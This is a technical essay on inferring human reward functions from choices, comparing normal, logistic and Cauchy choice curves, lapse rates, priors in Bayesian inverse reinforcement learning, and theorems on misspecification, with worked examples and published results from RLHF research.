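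Machine learning uses the logistic curve by default. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models from human judgements, describes the Bradley-Terry reward model, which uses this curve, as the canonical implementation. Two later papers treat that choice as an assumption that needs justification. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case under particular assumptions about those distributions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when a Bradley-Terry model can represent real preference probabilities, and notes that fitting one is convenient even when it can't.

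### What one mistake costs

A mistake at gap Δ lowers the logarithm of the likelihood by −log P(mistake). For large Δ, with each curve in its own units, this cost is approximately

Δ²/2 + log(Δ√(2π)) for the normal curve,

Δ for the logistic curve, and

log(πΔ) for the Cauchy curve.

On the common scale, the penalty for a mistake at a gap of Δ = 10 is 25.6 under the normal curve, 11.0 under the logistic and 3.5 under the Cauchy. The slope of the penalty matters more than its size, because the slope measures how strongly the mistake lowers the estimated gap. The slope grows roughly in proportion to Δ under the normal curve, levels off at 1 under the logistic, and shrinks like 1/Δ under the Cauchy.

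These differences matter when the same reward function also has to explain other choices, as it nearly always does. Suppose the customer dislikes queuing, and that each extra minute costs her the same amount of reward. On 100 days one of two queues is a minute longer than the other, and she joins the shorter one 75 times. All three curves put the cost of a minute at 1. Then one day she misreads a sign and joins a queue that is ten minutes longer. Refitting the model to all 101 choices gives these results:

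| Curve | Estimated cost of a minute | Predicted share joining the shorter queue, one-minute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.33 | 59% |
| Logistic | 0.56 | 65% |
| Cauchy | 0.93 | 74% |

With the normal curve, a single misread sign cuts the estimate of her dislike of queuing by two-thirds, and the model no longer describes the hundred ordinary days. The Cauchy estimate barely changes. But if she joined the longer queue on purpose because she doesn't mind waiting, the Cauchy estimate would be slower to reflect that.

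Few experiments compare the curves on data, and their results conflict. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolbox that tunes walking robots and exoskeletons by asking people which of two gaits they prefer. It reports that the logistic curve worked better than the normal one "because of its heavier-tailed distribution", but gives no figures. The formula divides the gap by a noise setting that the user chooses. After this division, the normal curve reaches 75 per cent at a gap of 0.67 and the logistic curve at 1.10. Swapping the curves without adjusting the setting therefore changes the steepness in the middle as well as the tail, and either change could have caused the improvement.

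Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on their main benchmarks. Their programs had to predict a number, such as the noise level of an aircraft wing section, after learning only which of two items had the larger value. The normal curve beat the logistic on all six datasets, with both linear models and boosted decision trees. On the wing data, boosted trees had an error variance of 6.2 with the normal curve and 47.5 with the logistic. The scale may again explain the difference, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the score but stretching the predictions does, and the standard logistic method fixes its noise scale at 1 whatever the units of the data.

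Linear models that used the normal curve failed badly on two housing datasets with targets between 0 and 50. Their error variances were about 1,460,000 and 197,000, against 23 and 21 with the logistic curve. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the targets in these datasets are heavy-tailed. That could explain the large errors, because under the normal curve's loss formula a wrongly ordered pair produces a larger correction as the predicted gap grows, so a few extreme items can make each correction larger than the last. Boosted trees still did better with the normal curve on the same two datasets, which suggests that the fitting method was partly responsible. Zhang and colleagues recommend the Cauchy curve as potentially more robust but report no results for it.

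### Answers given at random

A different way to protect the estimate is to keep the logistic curve and assume that people sometimes answer without regard to the options. If the lapse rate λ is the share of such random answers, half of them will be wrong by chance, and the probability of a mistake is

λ/2 + (1 − λ)/(1 + exp(Δ)).

As the gap grows, this falls to λ/2 and stops.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought learning from comparisons to modern neural networks. Raters watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. The paper adds to the Bradley-Terry model a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, on the grounds that raters have "a constant probability of making an error", which does not shrink to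 zero when the difference in reward becomes extreme. Half of the random answers are right, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5 per cent.

With such a floor, a mistake can never add more than −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the negative log-likelihood, and its effect on the estimate approaches zero as the gap grows. In the queuing example, a logistic curve with 10 per cent lapses, rescaled to put 75 per cent at a gap of 1, leaves the cost of a minute at 1.00 after the misread sign. The mistake moves the estimate even less than it does under the Cauchy curve, because a lapse can account for the whole incident.

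Allowing for lapses makes strong preferences hard to measure. Suppose a rater compares the same two clips 100 times and makes five mistakes. With no lapses, the logistic gap is log 19, or 2.94. If the analyst assumes 4 per cent lapses, inattention accounts for two of the five mistakes and the gap rises to 3.43. At 10 per cent, lapses account for all five, and the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows. Six mistakes would give an estimate of 4.49, and seven would give 3.78. At that lapse rate, a preference that people violate 4 per cent of the time and one that they never violate both get an infinite gap unless something else limits it.

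Christiano and colleagues limited the size of the learned rewards by penalizing large network weights, tuning the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a constant spread. In a system like this, the size of a very strong preference depends as much on the penalty as on the answers. To distinguish lapses from small differences in reward, an analyst needs comparisons so easy that only inattention could explain a mistake. Laboratory experiments can provide them.

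Christiano and colleagues say that the assumption helped in early experiments, but none of their six reported ablations removes it. Those ablations would have been a poor test anyway, because their synthetic labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the right lapse rate was zero. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues list human error, disagreement between raters and uneven timing of the labels as possible causes. The lapse term did not become part of the standard recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the plain logistic loss as canonical, and under that loss every mistaken label at a large reward gap contributes a gradient close to the maximum.

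### Losses that give up on bad mistakes

Researchers have studied the same problem in classification, where the mistakes are wrong labels in the training data. A fitting procedure tries to minimise a loss, which is convex if its slope never decreases. Under a convex loss, a wrong label that strongly contradicts the model pulls on the estimate at least as hard as one that contradicts it slightly. The normal and logistic losses are both convex. Convexity guarantees that the fitting procedure can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global, but it also prevents the pull from fading as the contradiction grows, which is what protects the Cauchy estimate.

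Boosting builds a strong classifier by adding up many weak ones. Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that boosting with a convex loss suffers from label noise, particularly when the weak classifiers are simple. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023), which recounts this theorem, explains that non-convex losses tend to do better because they implicitly give less weight to examples that the model gets wrong.

One way to get such a loss is to change the exponential itself. In 2010 Nan Ding and S. V. N. Vishwanathan proposed t-logistic regression, which replaces exp(x) with

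exp_t(x) = (1 + (1 − t)·x)^(1/(1−t)).

The t-exponential becomes the ordinary exponential as t approaches 1. For t above 1, it falls more slowly than the exponential as x becomes very negative, in proportion to |x|^(−1/(t − 1)). At t = 1.5, t-logistic regression assumes the same choice probabilities as those of a person who maximises reward plus the Tsallis entropy with index 1/2, apart from the scale of the reward.

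*Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (2017) adds a second setting. The first temperature, t₁, replaces the logarithm in the cost, so that a choice with predicted probability p costs

(1 − p^(1−t₁)) / (1 − t₁).

If the first temperature, t₁, is below 1, the loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − t₁), which is 5 at t₁ = 0.8. The second temperature controls the weight of the tail, as t does in t-logistic regression. The experiments in that paper indicate that non-convexity is crucial for resisting outliers and wrong labels. *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* (2019) builds a related pair of temperatures into the output layer of neural networks, and treats convexity and the light tail as separate defects of the ordinary logistic loss.

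One of the two temperatures gives the choice model a heavy tail, and the other bounds the loss. A heavy tail implies a rate of large mistakes, which the analyst can check against how often people make them. A bounded loss only caps the penalty for choices to which the model assigns very low probability. In general it does not correspond to any probability distribution over choices, so the analyst can't multiply it by a prior to get a posterior. Classification is also easier than reward inference because it only requires the right label. The prediction that a vegetarian will take the soup is the same whether her reward gap is 5 or 50, but reward inference has to estimate that gap.

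### The price of resisting slips

A slip has little effect on a heavy-tailed model's estimate of the gap when other choices constrain that estimate well, but too much effect when they don't. If the vegetarian slips once in 250 days of choosing between soup and ham, the estimated gap is 3.9 under the normal curve, 5.0 under the logistic and 80 under the Cauchy, on the common scale. A second slip reduces these to 3.6, 4.4 and 40. The Cauchy estimate halves because it is nearly inversely proportional to the number of slips, while the other two fall by about a tenth.

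The general rule comes from the slope of the inverted curve. If the probability of the better choice is p = F(Δ), then a small change in p changes the inferred gap by

dΔ/dp = 1/F′(Δ).

F′ is the density of the difference between the two noise terms, and it is small wherever the curve is flat. At 99 per cent agreement, the slope of the estimated gap against the agreement rate, 1/F′, is about 37 for the normal curve, 101 for the logistic and 3,200 for the Cauchy, each in its own units. On the common scale, the first two are 56 and 92. If an analyst has 1,000 choices with ten mistakes, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 for an estimate of 3.4 with the normal curve, 0.29 for 4.2 with the logistic, and 10 for 32 with the Cauchy.

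Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show what this does to predictions about choices that the data do not contain. They consider any model in which the probability of a choice is a smooth, increasing function F of the reward gap, running from 0 to 1. If the data give the probabilities for i against k and for k against j, the model must predict

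P(i over j) = F(F⁻¹(P(i over k)) + F⁻¹(P(k over j))).

Xu and Kankanhalli state a theorem that, for every smooth F, this prediction can become arbitrarily sensitive to P(i over k) as that probability approaches 1. By the chain rule, the sensitivity is a ratio of two slopes of F. The denominator is the slope at the reward gap between i and k, which goes to zero as the gap grows, while the numerator stays away from zero if i and j are close in reward. The theorem is slightly too broad, since a smooth curve could have ever-narrower steep steps arbitrarily far out. But it holds for the normal, logistic and Cauchy curves, whose slopes shrink steadily, so choosing a different tail can't remove the problem.

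They illustrate it with a Bradley-Terry model, for which the prediction becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + (1 − P(i over k))·(1 − P(k over j)) / (P(i over k)·P(k over j))).

Let k be a stale roll that hardly anyone wants, i soup and j curry. In the data, soup beats the roll 99 per cent of the time and the roll beats curry 2 per cent of the time. Two trained models both reproduce the second figure but miss the first by about one percentage point in opposite directions, with learned probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9801. For soup against curry, the first model then predicts 0.995 and the second 0.50. Two models with almost the same predictions on the training data therefore give very different predictions for this pair, one that people are nearly unanimous for soup and the other that they are indifferent. Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the first model in one place and 0.95 in another, but their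 formula gives 0.995 (it would give 0.95 for a learned probability of 0.999), which makes their point slightly stronger.

Soup and curry both beat the roll by a wide margin, and the model has to estimate the small gap between them by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. Heavy tails make that estimate less reliable. Suppose nobody has chosen between soup and curry directly, but each has beaten the roll 98 times in 100, so every curve predicts an even split between them. One more win for soup, making 99 in 100, raises the predicted share choosing soup over curry from 50 per cent to 61 under the normal curve, 67 under the logistic and 98 under the Cauchy.

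Such extreme sensitivity affects only a small part of the range of possible probabilities. According to Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the Bradley-Terry model, a prediction changes more than twice as fast as the probability it depends on in about 7 per cent of all combinations of the two input probabilities, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3 per cent. But those combinations always include a near-unanimous preference, so analysts who study strong preferences will encounter them more often than these percentages suggest.

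Xu and Kankanhalli also tested a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds using direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. The first animal beat the second in 99 per cent of their comparisons. The share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. They trained three models on each dataset and asked each 200 times for its preference. The learned probabilities jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. However, some of the jumps came where the theory predicts no special sensitivity, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may explain them. The experiment confirms that a trained language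 model's preferences can shift abruptly, but it is weaker evidence that the shape of the link function causes the shifts.

They propose two remedies. The first is to weaken dominant preferences in the data, which makes predictions steadier but understates the preferences people hold most firmly. They think this suits general-purpose models, but that it might be better to keep the strong preferences, despite the instability, when a model is trained only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. The second is to have people rank three or more options at a time, because by their measure the probability of a full ranking is less sensitive than that of a pairwise choice. But the standard model of rankings, Plackett-Luce, implies Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair, so a prediction about soup and curry that rests on comparisons with the roll is as fragile as before. Asking people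 to choose directly between soup and curry would help more, since the model would no longer have to infer a small gap from two large ones.

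## How the prior decides preferences the data barely test

If a customer occasionally chooses the option she likes less, those choices limit how strong a preference we can infer. If she never does, or never faces the choice, her choices set no upper limit, and the size of the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

Bayesian IRL makes the prior explicit. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave each state its own reward and put a prior on these rewards. They suggested a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax for an analyst who knows nothing, and a normal or Laplace prior if most states have negligible rewards. (The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|r|/s), where s is its scale.) For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they proposed a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the allowed range. For adventure games, they used an Ising prior,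 borrowed from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of neighbouring states.

The normal and Laplace priors are thin-tailed, and the uniform and Beta priors rule out any reward beyond a fixed limit. All four treat the rewards of different states as independent. A prior that links them lets choices about one state inform the estimate for another that never comes up. If the customer with the peanut allergy has often refused walnuts, a prior that links the two will raise the estimate of her aversion to peanuts. Whether it should do so depends on facts about allergies that her lunch choices don't show.

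Many IRL methods have an implicit prior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 IRL algorithm has no stated prior, but Ramachandran and Amir proved that it returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior when the demonstrations completely specify an optimal policy. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) found that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework.

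### Preferences that nobody violates

Statisticians call it separation when a weighted sum of the features predicts every recorded choice perfectly. *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) gives an example that uses sex, race and income to predict whether survey respondents voted Republican, with a separate logistic regression for each American presidential election from 1952 to 2000. In the 1964 sample, every black respondent supported the Democrats, so the best-fitting weight on race is minus infinity. The software printed a finite number, but its size depended only on how many steps the fitting procedure took before it stopped.

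Analysts often deal with separation by deleting features until the estimates are finite. Gelman and colleagues point out that this tends to remove the strongest predictors. In reward inference, it would remove the features that represent preferences people never violate.

In maximum-entropy IRL, if a driver's record happens to contain no dangerous road, the best-fitting weight on danger diverges because of separation. More generally, a finite solution exists only if the observed feature averages lie strictly inside the range that mixtures of the available paths can produce.

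### Twenty lunches and two thousand

The vegetarian from the canteen shows how much the prior contributes. Let w be her reward gap between soup and ham, and suppose she has chosen soup at all n lunches. With β = 1, the likelihood is

(1 / (1 + exp(−w)))ⁿ,

which rises towards 1 as w grows. After 20 lunches it is 0.874 at a gap of 5 and practically 1 at a gap of 100, so the data favour the larger gap by only 14 per cent.

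The most probable gap is the one at which the upward slope of the log-likelihood equals the downward slope of the log-prior:

n / (1 + exp(w)) = w for a standard normal prior,

n / (1 + exp(w)) = 1 for a Laplace prior with scale 1, and

n / (1 + exp(w)) = 2w / (1 + w²) for a Cauchy prior with scale 1.

The table gives the solutions, along with the posterior mean, which is the average of w over the posterior.

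| Prior | Most probable gap, 20 lunches | Mean gap, 20 lunches | Most probable gap, 2,000 lunches | Mean gap, 2,000 lunches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Laplace | 2.9 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Cauchy | 3.6 | infinite | 9.1 | infinite |

With no lunches, the most probable gap is zero under all three priors. Under the Laplace prior, it stays at exactly zero until the third lunch.

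The most probable gaps are fairly similar because the likelihood levels off once w is well above log n, which is 3.0 for 20 lunches and 7.6 for 2,000. A record without violations is good evidence that the gap is not much smaller than log n, but almost no evidence of how much larger it might be. Above log n, the posterior has nearly the same shape as the prior. After 20 lunches, the probability that the gap exceeds 10 is about 33 per cent under the Cauchy prior, 0.09 per cent under the Laplace and 10⁻²¹ under the normal. Even 2,000 lunches, which would take her eight years, can't distinguish a gap of 20 from one of 200.

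With a uniform prior, the analyst still has to choose an upper limit for the gap, and that limit is the most probable value however many lunches there are. After 20 lunches, the posterior mean is 6.6 if the limit is 10 and 52 if it is 100.

### Leaving room for a few large weights

Heavy-tailed priors have a clear advantage when the data do give a precise estimate of a large weight. Suppose a long and varied record gives estimates of 10 for one weight and 0.5 for another, each with a standard error of 1. A standard normal prior moves the most probable values to 5 and 0.25. A Laplace prior with scale 1 moves them to 9 and 0, and a Cauchy prior with scale 1 to 9.8 and 0.17. The Cauchy prior shrinks the small weight by about two-thirds but leaves the large one almost unchanged, which an analyst would want if people have many slight preferences and a few very strong ones.

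Gelman and colleagues recommend Cauchy priors for logistic regression for a similar reason. After putting the features on a common scale, they give each weight a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5. They reason that a change of 5 on the logistic scale moves a probability from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and that a single feature rarely has a larger effect. They compared priors by predicting held-out cases in 45 public datasets. A Cauchy prior with scale 0.75 had a smaller average error than the normal and Laplace priors and the other Cauchy scales, though other priors did better on some datasets. They chose the wider scale of 2.5 as a default because they preferred to assume less than they knew.

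They suspect that the Cauchy prior did well because logistic regressions tend to have many small weights and occasional large ones. But the datasets covered subjects such as edible mushrooms, spam and chess endgames, so they are weak evidence about human preferences. The comparison also scored predicted probabilities, which hardly change when a weight rises from 10 to 100.

The horseshoe prior, which Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2009) describe in *Handling Sparsity via the Horseshoe*, separates small and large weights more sharply. Each weight wⱼ has a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the product of two random scales:

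wⱼ ~ N(0, τ²λⱼ²), with λⱼ ~ C⁺(0, 1).

C⁺ is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution. All the weights share the scale τ, and a small τ pulls them all towards zero. Each weight also has its own scale λⱼ, whose heavy-tailed prior lets a few weights stay large. In a linear regression with a suitable τ, the prior on the fraction by which each estimate shrinks has peaks at 0 and 1, so its graph looks like a horseshoe. *Bayesian Fused Lasso Modeling for Binary Data* (2023) contrasts this with the Laplace prior, which shrinks true zeros too little and large weights too much.

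### When the posterior has no mean

The heavy tail loses its advantage under separation, because the data don't bound the weight and a prior that barely shrinks large weights doesn't either. For the vegetarian, the likelihood approaches 1 as w grows, and the Cauchy density falls as 1/w². The posterior mean is therefore infinite, since the integral of w × 1/w² diverges.

Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, worked out when the posterior mean of a weight exists in a model with many features. They call a feature a solitary separator if its sign alone separates the two outcomes, ignoring cases where the feature is zero. With independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a weight exists if and only if its feature is not a solitary separator. Normal priors, and Student-t priors with more than one degree of freedom, always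 give a finite mean.

In an ordinary regression, following Gelman and colleagues' advice to centre the features can make the posterior mean exist. Ghosh and colleagues describe a dataset of 100 cases in which a yes-or-no feature separates the data by itself when coded as 0 and 1, but not when coded as −0.5 and 0.5. Centring doesn't help with comparisons between options, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two options' features, and subtracting the same number from both leaves the difference unchanged. If the vegetarian has never chosen the dish with more meat, the meat feature is a solitary separator however the analyst codes it.

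A finite mean can still be implausibly large. Ghosh and colleagues analysed a medical dataset in which 22 yes-or-no features predict whether cardiologists judged a heart image abnormal. After centring, every posterior mean existed, but the mean for one feature involved in the separation was 10.0 under Cauchy priors, 3.2 under t priors with seven degrees of freedom and 2.7 under normal priors. Predictions were also slightly worse under Cauchy priors, with 27.3 per cent of the 187 test cases misclassified, compared with 25.7 per cent under t priors and 25.1 per cent under normal priors. On a diabetes dataset without separation, the priors performed almost identically. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend normal priors when there is separation and regard Cauchy priors as a good default otherwise.

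The horseshoe also has Cauchy tails, and Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, point out that it has much the same problem under separation. Their regularised version multiplies the horseshoe's normal density by a second one, N(0, s²). Small weights are shrunk as before, while a weight that the horseshoe barely shrinks still has a normal prior with standard deviation s. They generally advise giving s² a distribution of its own, which turns the prior on these large weights into a Student-t. The analyst therefore still has to specify how large the largest preferences are likely to be.

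### Planning with an uncertain reward

Posterior means matter because planners use them. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the reward function is uncertain, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss. A planner can therefore replace the whole posterior with its mean, provided the mean exists.

Suppose a program orders lunch for the vegetarian after observing 20 lunches without ham. She would like a pie 0.5 more than the soup if the pie contained no ham, but with probability p it contains ham, which lowers its reward by w. The program should order the pie if p times the posterior mean of w is below 0.5. It therefore accepts up to a 23 per cent chance of ham under the normal prior and 14 per cent under the Laplace. Under the Cauchy prior, the posterior mean of w is infinite, so the program rejects the pie at any probability above zero. It also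 can't compare two risky pies, because a one-in-a-million chance of ham and an even chance both give an expected reward of minus infinity. If she had never faced a choice involving ham, the posterior would have heavy tails in both directions, and its mean would be undefined.

This divergence is slow, however. If the analyst caps w at 100, the mean under the Cauchy prior is about 11, and the program accepts up to a 4.4 per cent chance of ham. With a cap of 1,000, the mean is about 18 and the limit is 2.7 per cent. With a cap of 10,000, they are about 26 and 1.9 per cent. A capped Cauchy prior is therefore usable, though the program's caution depends partly on the cap. Bayesian IRL estimates the mean from random draws, but this only hides the problem, because the result depends on the largest values drawn so far. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' simulations, the running mean of a separated weight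 was still diverging after a million draws.

Thin tails have the opposite fault, because they can lead the program to underestimate a strong preference. After 2,000 lunches without ham, the normal prior gives a posterior mean of 5.9 for the strength of the person's aversion to ham. If a ham dish had other qualities worth 6, the program would order it for a vegetarian who may regard eating meat as seriously wrong.

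A more cautious planner could give extra weight to the possibility that a reward is very low. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study one such rule for language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well under a reward model, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If c is the size of that penalty, their cautious rule replaces an uncertain reward r with

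−c · log E[exp(−r/c)].

They derive the rule by supposing that an adversary can shift the distribution of r towards low values but incurs a penalty for doing so. As c grows, the result approaches the ordinary mean, and as c falls to zero, it approaches the worst possible value. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2c). They also derive an optimistic rule by removing both minus signs from the original rule's formula.

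These rules treat rare disasters very differently. The bridge that collapses once in a thousand crossings has an average reward of −10. With c = 1, the optimistic rule gives it a value of −0.001 and the cautious rule gives it −9,993.

The cautious rule needs a thinner lower tail than the mean does. If the lower tail falls only as a power of r, the average of exp(−r/c) is infinite, so the option's value is minus infinity for every c. This rules out all Student-t distributions, including those with a finite mean. Under the Laplace prior, the value is finite only when c is large enough. For the vegetarian after 20 lunches, that prior gives ham an average reward of −3.5 relative to soup. The cautious value is −4.1 at c = 2 and goes to minus infinity as c falls to 1. Under the normal prior, the cautious value is finite for every c.

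Hahami and colleagues note that their formula requires the exponential average to exist. For heavy tails, they suggest quantile-based measures such as the average over the worst tenth of cases. That average is finite for a Student-t distribution with more than one degree of freedom, but it is also minus infinity under a Cauchy distribution. A single quantile would still be finite. For example, after 20 lunches, the vegetarian's gap has a 90 per cent chance of being below about 33 under the Cauchy prior, and a program could plan with that number. Hahami and colleagues' argument is mathematical, and they report no experiments on trained models.

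### Treating avoidance as a ban

An analyst can also accept the infinite weight and interpret it as a prohibition. In 2020 Scobee and Sastry did this within maximum-entropy IRL. They started with a known reward function for ordinary goals, such as short journeys, and looked for states or actions the demonstrator seemed to regard as forbidden.

Forbidding a state removes every path through it and raises the probability of each remaining path by the same factor. Suppose the reward function predicts that a driver will take a certain tunnel on 20 per cent of trips, yet 30 recorded trips all avoid it. Banning the tunnel multiplies the probability of each recorded trip by 1/0.8, and the probability of the whole record by about 800. If the predicted share were 0.1 per cent, the probability of the whole record would rise by a factor of only 1.03. Comparing the record's probability with and without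 the ban therefore helps distinguish a road the driver avoids from one she would rarely have had reason to use.

Banning any state that the driver never entered raises the likelihood at least slightly, so the procedure needs a stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry add the most informative bans first and stop when another would contribute little. The stopping threshold partly serves the purpose of a prior in Bayesian IRL.

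The data also can't distinguish a ban from a strong dislike. If the tunnel merely lowered a trip's reward by 5, the driver would use it on 0.17 per cent of trips, and the probability of the 30 recorded trips would be 95 per cent of its value under the ban. But the two interpretations lead to different advice when the passenger is in labour and the tunnel is the fastest way to the hospital. Assuming a ban makes sense when there is independent reason to think the person would accept no trade-off. However, a single later trip through the tunnel would rule out the ban, because such a trip has zero probability under it.

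### A prior on the chance of winning

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) keep rewards finite by putting the prior on a probability. Their program learns from comparisons between recorded runs, such as two attempts by a robot to reach a target. They set the average reward to zero, so a run with reward r beats an average run with probability φ = 1/(1 + exp(−r)). They then give φ a Beta(a, b) prior.

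The corresponding density of r is proportional to

exp(a·r) / (1 + exp(r))^(a+b).

For large r, this density falls as exp(−b·r), so its tail is thin, like a Laplace prior's. The parameters a and b act as counts of imaginary wins and losses against an average run. After n real wins over average runs and no losses, the most probable reward is log((n + a)/b). With a = b = 1, this is 3.0 after 20 wins and 7.6 after 2,000, almost the same as with the Laplace prior in the vegetarian example.

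In the full method, a neural network estimates a and b for each run from the comparisons, so that runs with few comparisons get a wide prior. The likelihood then uses the same comparisons, and this double counting can make the posterior too confident. A second network learns a distribution of rewards, and the planner maximises the average return over the worst share of outcomes.

Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots whose route included a region with random disturbances. A four-legged robot spent an average of 58 time steps per run in the risky region with standard reward learning and 22 with their method. With a uniform prior instead of the learned one, it spent 44, so the learned prior accounts for a good part of the improvement. The worst tenth of runs had an average return of −2,215 with the learned prior, −2,577 with the uniform prior and −3,092 with the standard method.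 Because their method was more cautious, its average return over all runs was slightly worse than the standard method's, −1,896 against −1,815.

The design of these tests favoured the method. Runs through the risky region varied more, so each appeared in fewer comparisons, and avoiding runs with few comparisons meant avoiding danger. Xu and colleagues expect something similar in language models, because harmful sentences are rare in the training data. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, and report that their method reduced harmful answers to 280 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. But an answer can also be rare because few people need it, and a planner that avoids options with few comparisons would avoid that answer too.

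## Theorems on inference with the wrong choice model

Besides the tail of the choice model, an analyst can misjudge how far ahead a person plans, what she believes about the roads, or whether her actions serve her own interests. Several theorems describe how far such mistakes can distort the inferred reward function. Most of these theorems hold whatever the shape of the tail, so they also limit how much a better tail could improve the inference.

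### What choices leave open under the right model

Even an analyst with exactly the right model and unlimited data cannot detect two kinds of change to a reward function, because they leave behaviour the same under the softmax and causal-entropy models. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that these are the only such changes.

One is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

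R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. A driver who passes through a village gains γΦ(village) on the way in and loses Φ(village) one step later, when rewards count for γ times as much. The two amounts cancel, so no route becomes more attractive relative to the others.

The other change, S′-redistribution, applies to actions whose results depend on chance. Only an action's average reward affects behaviour, so reward can move from one possible result to another as long as the average stays the same. The bridge collapses once in a thousand crossings, and a collapse has a reward of −10,000. A driver who fears the collapse behaves exactly like one who dislikes the bridge itself and has a reward of −10 for every crossing. If engineers made the bridge safe, the first driver would start using it and the second would still avoid it. Results with probability zero don't affect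 the average, so their rewards can take any value, like the allergic customer's reward for peanuts.

Under either model, an analyst can learn how a person ranks all policies in the environment where she was observed, but not how she would rank them elsewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out that no standard model guarantees that the inferred reward gives even the right optimal policy after the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that data from several environments help; for example, watching both drivers before and after the repair would tell them apart.

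### Preferences or irrationality

Inferring preferences is harder when the analyst doesn't know the choice model and tries to learn it from the same behaviour. The customer who took soup on nine days out of ten may prefer soup by 2.2 and choose with β = 1. She may instead prefer the sandwich by 2.2 and choose with β = −1, so that she usually picks what she wants less. Or she may not care about lunch and take the soup out of habit. All three explanations fit the record equally well. The first two also predict the same choices from every other menu, so watching her choose from more menus can't distinguish them.

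Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument in general form in 2018. They call a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour a planner, and they showed that any behaviour can be split in many ways into a planner and a reward function. Choosing the simplest pair does not reliably identify the true one, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite adds almost nothing to the description. A zero reward, with a planner that just reproduces the behaviour, may even be simpler than the truth. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as an impossibility theorem, under which a program that learns both parts from one stream of data and favours joint simplicity will always admit degenerate solutions.

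Researchers have responded by using information from outside the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that analysts need normative assumptions about which actions reveal what a person wants. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases separately from their rewards, using demonstrations on many similar tasks, but found this difficult without prior knowledge. In 2021 Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that a program can sometimes infer a person's reward better from irrational behaviour than from optimal behaviour, provided it correctly models the person's kind of irrationality.

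None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the analyst has only the customer's behaviour. Asking the customer what she wants doesn't get around the theorem, because the analyst then has to assume that her answers reflect her wants. Almost everyone who uses IRL assumes a positive β, which is sensible for someone choosing lunch but doesn't come from the data.

### Which errors a model tolerates

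Once the analyst has fixed a model, the remaining question is how much harm it does if it is somewhat wrong. Let f be the model the analyst assumes and g the one that describes how the person really behaves. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is R*, an analyst with unlimited data settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

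1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε;
2. whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε;
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce;
4. f and g are not the same.

The first condition guarantees that the inferred reward function is close to the true one. The second excludes models that would fail even if they were right, and the third ensures that the analyst never observes behaviour that the model rules out.

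The 2023 paper used an all-or-nothing version, in which the inferred reward function had to have either the same optimal policies as the true one or the same ranking of all policies. The table gives the errors that each standard model tolerates under these two requirements.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
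| Perfect optimality | none | none |
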